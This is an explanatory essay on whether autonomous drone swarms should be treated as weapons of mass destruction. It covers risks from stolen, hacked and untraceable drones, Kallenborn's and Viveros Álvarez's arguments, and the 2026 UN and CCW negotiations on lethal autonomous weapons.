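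This could change if, as Choussat expects, smugglers got hold of drones mass-produced for armies. At the one minute per drone assumed earlier, one person could prepare ten thousand in about a month of full-time work. Getting and storing that many without anyone noticing would be the hard part.

### Stolen and hacked weapons

The operator argument depends on knowing who the operator is. When Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, it took about 2,300 armoured Humvees from the Iraqi army, according to Iraq's prime minister. It needed a driver for each vehicle and someone to fire each gun. A group that captured ten thousand working autonomous drones would need far fewer people to use them.

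Engineers could make stolen drones less useful by fitting them with coded locks, like the ones that keep a thief from setting off an American nuclear weapon. But soldiers under fire may not want a weapon that requires a code, and an army that uses up thousands of cheap drones a day may not pay for good locks.

Hackers could take control of autonomous weapons without physically obtaining them. In 2011 Iran obtained an American surveillance drone almost intact and said it had taken control of the drone in flight, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Even if Iran was telling the truth, it captured only one aircraft. A flaw in software shared by thousands of drones might let a hacker redirect all of them.

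A drone that accepts no radio signals after launch is harder to hack in flight, but a hacker could still tamper with its software before launch, for example through an update. Its owner also can't call it back, which removes one of the best safeguards against a runaway drone.

A defender of the operator argument could reply that the thief or hacker has become the user. But then the good character of the army that bought the weapon is little reassurance. We would have to consider everyone who might get control of it, and how many people each could kill with it.

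### Attacks that nobody can trace

Governments deter attacks partly by threatening to retaliate, which works only if they can find out who attacked. Roughly, an attack is worth making for someone who thinks only about gains and losses if:

gain > chance of being identified and punished × cost of the punishment

Suppose the attacker would gain 10 from the attack and lose 100 from the punishment. The threat deters him if he thinks the chance of punishment is more than 10%. If he thinks the chance is only 5%, the victim would have to threaten a punishment more than twice as severe to deter him.

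Drones have already made this harder. In September 2019, drones and missiles badly damaged Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. UN experts later concluded that the Houthis had not launched it. Neither Washington nor Riyadh openly retaliated with force. Nobody claimed responsibility for the Homs attack.

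Those attacks did not depend on autonomous choice of targets, so the danger of anonymity already exists without autonomy. Autonomy could make it worse, because there may be no control signal to trace and no pilot to arrest. At Kherson, the Commission identified some of the drone units with the help of videos and boasts about the attacks on Telegram, which an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not post.

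Very large attacks are harder to hide, because ten thousand drones leave wreckage and someone has to make, ship and store them. Investigators traced the RSF's suppliers across several countries during a war. An attacker is therefore most likely to stay anonymous when the attack is small. But even a small attack could do great harm if the victim blamed the wrong country and went to war with it.

### Factories and defences

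Sceptics such as Scharre reply that only an industrial state can produce such weapons in very large numbers, and that defences will improve as the weapons do. They are probably right about production, but a group can fight with weapons made in other countries, as the RSF does. Who gets autonomous weapons therefore depends largely on what the producers sell, whom they sell it to, and how well they guard the rest.

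Ukraine's defences have improved quickly, and it now makes cheap drones that chase and destroy other drones. Yet the number of civilians killed there by short-range drones almost doubled in a year. This shows that civilian deaths can rise even while defences improve. It doesn't prove that the defences have become worse, because Russia may have launched more of these drones.

Places that cannot afford such defences are worse off. According to a UN press release, 29 drone strikes attributed to the RSF hit power and fuel facilities in 11 Sudanese states between 20 October and 4 November 2026. The resulting blackouts interrupted surgery, dialysis and water supplies for people far from the front.

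## Should autonomous weapons be treated in law as weapons of mass destruction?

The law probably should not treat autonomous weapons as a class as weapons of mass destruction, because most could kill only a few people in one attack. A very large swarm that hunts people might deserve the label, but the label alone would ban little. Governments are instead arguing about which autonomous weapons to prohibit and whether any new rules should be binding.

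### What the label would change

Classifying autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction (WMD) would matter first under two treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from putting WMD in orbit or stationing them elsewhere in space, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bars states from placing them on the ocean floor beyond coastal waters. Both treaties cover nuclear weapons and other WMD but do not define WMD, so they would cover drone swarms if their members agreed that swarms are WMD.

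Neither treaty bans owning WMD or using them anywhere else. A state could accept that its drone swarm is a WMD, keep 100,000 of the drones in a warehouse and fly them over a battlefield without breaking either treaty.

The treaties that limit ownership apply specifically to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 covers the same weapons and requires states to keep them, and the means of delivering them, away from terrorists and other armed groups. It would cover a drone designed to spray nerve agent, but not one with an ordinary explosive charge, even if that drone were called a weapon of mass destruction. States would have to write new rules to control swarms as strictly as nerve agents, and they could do that without using the label.

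The label might have more effect on decisions to go to war. Kallenborn cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll about Syria, in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military intervention. Support rose to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against civilians, and to 70 percent if it lost control of its stockpile. President Trump ordered strikes after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. But the pollsters asked about chemical weapons by name, and people have had a particular horror of gas since the First World War, so the poll is weak evidence that they would react the same way to drones that a government had reclassified as weapons of mass destruction.

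### Kallenborn's proposals

In his Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn wants the United States to declare formally that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are WMD. He also proposes export controls on them, penalties for violators, and a role for the government offices that already work to stop the spread of WMD. He thinks keeping swarms off the seabed could also protect submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

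He admits that checking compliance would be very hard, because full autonomy "exists primarily in code". A software update could let a drone that needs a pilot today operate without one, whereas uranium is a physical material that inspectors can measure. He suggests partial remedies, such as weapons that work only after an operator proves his identity.

He also wants governments to discuss when the use of a swarm would justify military intervention. In his view, an attack on civilians with ten thousand drones might justify it, but an attack on a military base with two drones during a war probably wouldn't. So even if a swarm were labeled a weapon of mass destruction, he thinks governments would still have to consider the number of drones and their target before deciding how to respond.

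A second article by Kallenborn, *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020), defends the term against people who would rather drop it. Many specialists prefer "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which is much clearer because a weapon either belongs to one of the four types or doesn't. But "CBRN" puts a criminal who throws acid in the same category as a state with a chemical arsenal, and it gives no guidance on whether a new kind of weapon should be treated the same way. "Mass destruction" at least names the property that makes these weapons alarming.

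Kallenborn adds that arms control has worked best for the weapons on the UN's list. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the main treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while 32 states, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out of the treaty against landmines. He is right about the pattern, but the label may not have caused it. The nuclear treaty lets those five countries keep their bombs. Many generals thought gas and germs were of little use in battle, whereas drones are among the weapons armies now want most.

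### A lawyer's argument

Viveros Álvarez goes further in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, claiming that swarms "virtually amount to WMD". She is a Mexican lawyer who was serving on the UN's advisory body on AI when she wrote the article for the law blog Opinio Juris in 2024.

The UN's definition doesn't explain what the listed weapons have in common, so Viveros Álvarez turns to two dissenting opinions by judges of the International Court of Justice. In 1996 Judge Shahabuddeen objected to nuclear weapons because a single use could "kill millions" and because they could not comply with the law of war. In 2016 Judge Cançado Trindade wrote that nobody can limit the effects of WMD to military targets. Viveros Álvarez argues that drone swarms can grow until they are destructive enough to count as WMD, and that no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones at once. She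 adds that mistakes could spread through a swarm, so that if one drone mistook a school bus for a target, the others might attack school buses too.

Shahabuddeen's standard comes from a dissenting opinion, not a ruling of the court, and it would be hard for a swarm to meet. Even if one drone in ten killed a person, killing a million people would take ten million drones.

Requiring a WMD to be indiscriminate causes a different problem, because it would leave out the accurate drones in *Slaughterbots*. *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2023) quotes their salesman's claim that they could kill "the bad half" of a city.

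Viveros Álvarez also argues that using a WMD would by definition be an international crime, because the harm would be so widespread. But whether an attack is a crime against humanity depends on it targeting civilians in a widespread or systematic way, not on the type of weapon. The UN investigators at Kherson found that Russian units had committed such a crime with small commercial drones. Viveros Álvarez concedes that a small cluster of drones may not be a WMD. If the drones carried nerve gas, she would call the gas the WMD and the drones the delivery vehicles.

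### The precedent of Iraq

Governments have misused the term "weapons of mass destruction" before. The Bush administration justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by claiming that Iraq was hiding such weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Critics say the phrase encouraged the public to fear chemical and biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. Kallenborn accepts that the term is vague, but he doubts that this confusion explains much, since the Syrian poll suggests Americans would support intervention over chemical weapons alone.

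The term might be even easier to misuse with drones. Dozens of countries have military drones, and the only difference between one that needs a pilot and one that doesn't may be software. A government that wanted a pretext for war could claim that its neighbour's drone factory was making WMD, and the neighbour would find it hard to prove otherwise.

### "Comparable in destructive effect"

Under the UN's wording, a new weapon is a WMD if it is comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb or to the other weapons on the list. The table applies this test to swarms of four sizes by comparing the number of people they would kill with the death tolls of the Tokyo sarin attack, which killed about 13 people, and the Hiroshima bomb, which killed about 70,000 at once. As before, the estimates assume that between one in a thousand and one in ten drones kills somebody.

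| Drones launched | Deaths | Comparable to the Tokyo attack? | Comparable to Hiroshima? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One at most | No | No |
| 1,000 | 1 to 100 | Possibly | No |
| 100,000 | 100 to 10,000 | Yes | No |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Yes | Possibly |

Kallenborn's rule of thumb is that a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction if it has 1,000 drones, each carrying about as much explosive as a hand grenade. He calls for more modelling to find a less arbitrary threshold. Under the table's assumptions, his swarm might kill one person or a hundred. He doesn't expect any swarm to match the largest nuclear bombs, and groups swarms with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear weapons.

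The payload matters as well as the number of drones. Ten large drones that each dropped a heavy bomb on a crowd could kill more people than a thousand small ones. These weapons are difficult to classify by type because the same model of drone could be fairly harmless in one quantity and catastrophic in another. A single nuclear bomb is a WMD even in storage, but a single small drone is not, and there is no obvious number at which a stock of drones becomes one.

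A treaty could limit the number of drones in a swarm. Kallenborn admits that if states banned swarms of more than 1,000 drones, somebody might build a swarm of 999, but he thinks the ban would still make a swarm of 10,000 less likely. An attacker could get around the ban by launching ten swarms of 999 together, or by launching 10,000 drones that don't communicate with each other. Those 10,000 drones would not be a swarm, but they might kill nearly as many people.

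States have limited the number of conventional weapons before without classifying them as WMD. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each. But inspectors can find and count tanks much more easily than small drones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably a better model. Under the convention, chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone intends to gas people with it, but not if a city uses it to disinfect drinking water. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly prohibit those meant to attack people. The ban would cover two such weapons as well as ten thousand, so nobody would have to decide how many count as a WMD.

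### What the UN decided in 2026

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. According to The Straits Times, nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the vote took place in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, though some news reports describe it as a decision of the General Assembly. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December and had apparently not voted on this one by late November. Such resolutions don't oblige states to do anything.

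An "instrument" need not be legally binding, which may help explain the large majority. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules at the November conference in Geneva.

The conference was the seventh of the review conferences that CCW members hold every five years. It opened on 16 November. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* describes how Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who said that delegates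 never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week.

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, an addition to the CCW that would bind the states that accept it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a clear majority backed this early in the week but kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that favours a treaty, but Rauf gives much the same account of the wording.

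The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Anews reports that they can also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. That is true, but any member of the CCW can block it.

### Where the main parties stand

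The United States had proposed five more years of expert talks leading to a non-binding text. According to the Bulgarian news report *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* (Vesti.bg, 2026), it argued in a working paper of 4 November that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons and that states can update non-binding rules more quickly as technology changes. It also said that nobody had shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that suitable autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians.

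Russia also opposes binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks, while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept.

China's position is less clear. Cyprus Mail's *Nations meet at UN for killer robot talks as regulation lags* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Amnesty International listed China with the United States, Russia and India as preferring national guidelines or existing law. China abstained in October 2026, yet Antena 3 includes it among the countries that supported a new protocol in Geneva or were open to one. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

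Brazil, Ireland and Norway led the effort to start negotiations, according to a statement by Lex International in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). France and Germany were among the 44 states that backed a working paper from Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), but Antena 3 reports that both argued for a non-binding agreement in Geneva. Campaign groups wanted much more, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

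The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for almost the same bans.

### What the two bans would do

The ban on unpredictable weapons mainly addresses the runaway claim. People who can't predict what a weapon will attack can't be confident of stopping it in time. The ban would also apply to a swarm whose drones might copy one another's mistakes. But it probably wouldn't cover a fleet whose weapons had passed every test but all shared a rare fault, because the owners would believe they could predict the fleet's behavior.

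The Future of Life Institute (2024) warns in a guide for diplomats that a more predictable weapon can still be very effective for massacre. A reliability test can't address that danger, because a weapon that reliably kills members of one ethnic group would pass it. The ban on targeting people would prohibit such a weapon however reliable it was.

This second ban would rule out a sentry gun that fired only at enemy soldiers, even if the gun made fewer mistakes than human guards. It would still let armies build drones that attack vehicles, which may have civilians inside, and an engineer might later retrain those drones to recognise people. Türk's version is meant to close part of this gap by covering weapons that target people "in practice" as well as by design. A ruler who planned a genocide would ignore the ban, but he might find it harder to buy the weapons if fewer countries made them.

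### Is existing law enough?

The United States relies on holding the users of weapons responsible. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it noted that the law of war applies to the use of any weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this law already requires armies to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the State Department wanted the CCW's experts to clarify how this law restricts autonomous weapons, and that the law requires human commanders to be accountable.

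This is close to the operator argument, and it is right about deliberate massacres, because killing civilians on purpose is illegal with any weapon and no new treaty is needed to make it a crime. Critics reply that responsibility may be unclear when a machine chooses the target, but commanders can still be held responsible for risks they knowingly take.

But rules about use do not limit how many weapons a state can build, which is what the scalability claim is about. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of poison gas in war but let states make and store it. Iraq had joined the protocol but still used gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and keeping chemical weapons, and its members have since destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Syria used chemical weapons even after joining,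 but far less gas is now available to any ruler who wants to break the law.

Existing law also leaves each state to judge its own weapons. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether new weapons would be illegal. Viveros Álvarez says a large autonomous swarm could never pass such a review. If she is right, existing law already forbids these swarms, as the American argument suggests. But a government that wants one is unlikely to find its own design illegal.

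### A treaty without the great powers

States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the CCW, where no single country would have a veto. Norway led such talks on cluster bombs, the Oslo Process, which produced a treaty in 2008. Rauf thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are increasingly prepared to do the same if the CCW remains blocked, and that much depends on what the experts achieve in 2027 and 2028.

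The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster-bomb treaty, and at least the first two would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could still discourage its members from making or exporting the weapons, and might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. But members might leave if they felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.
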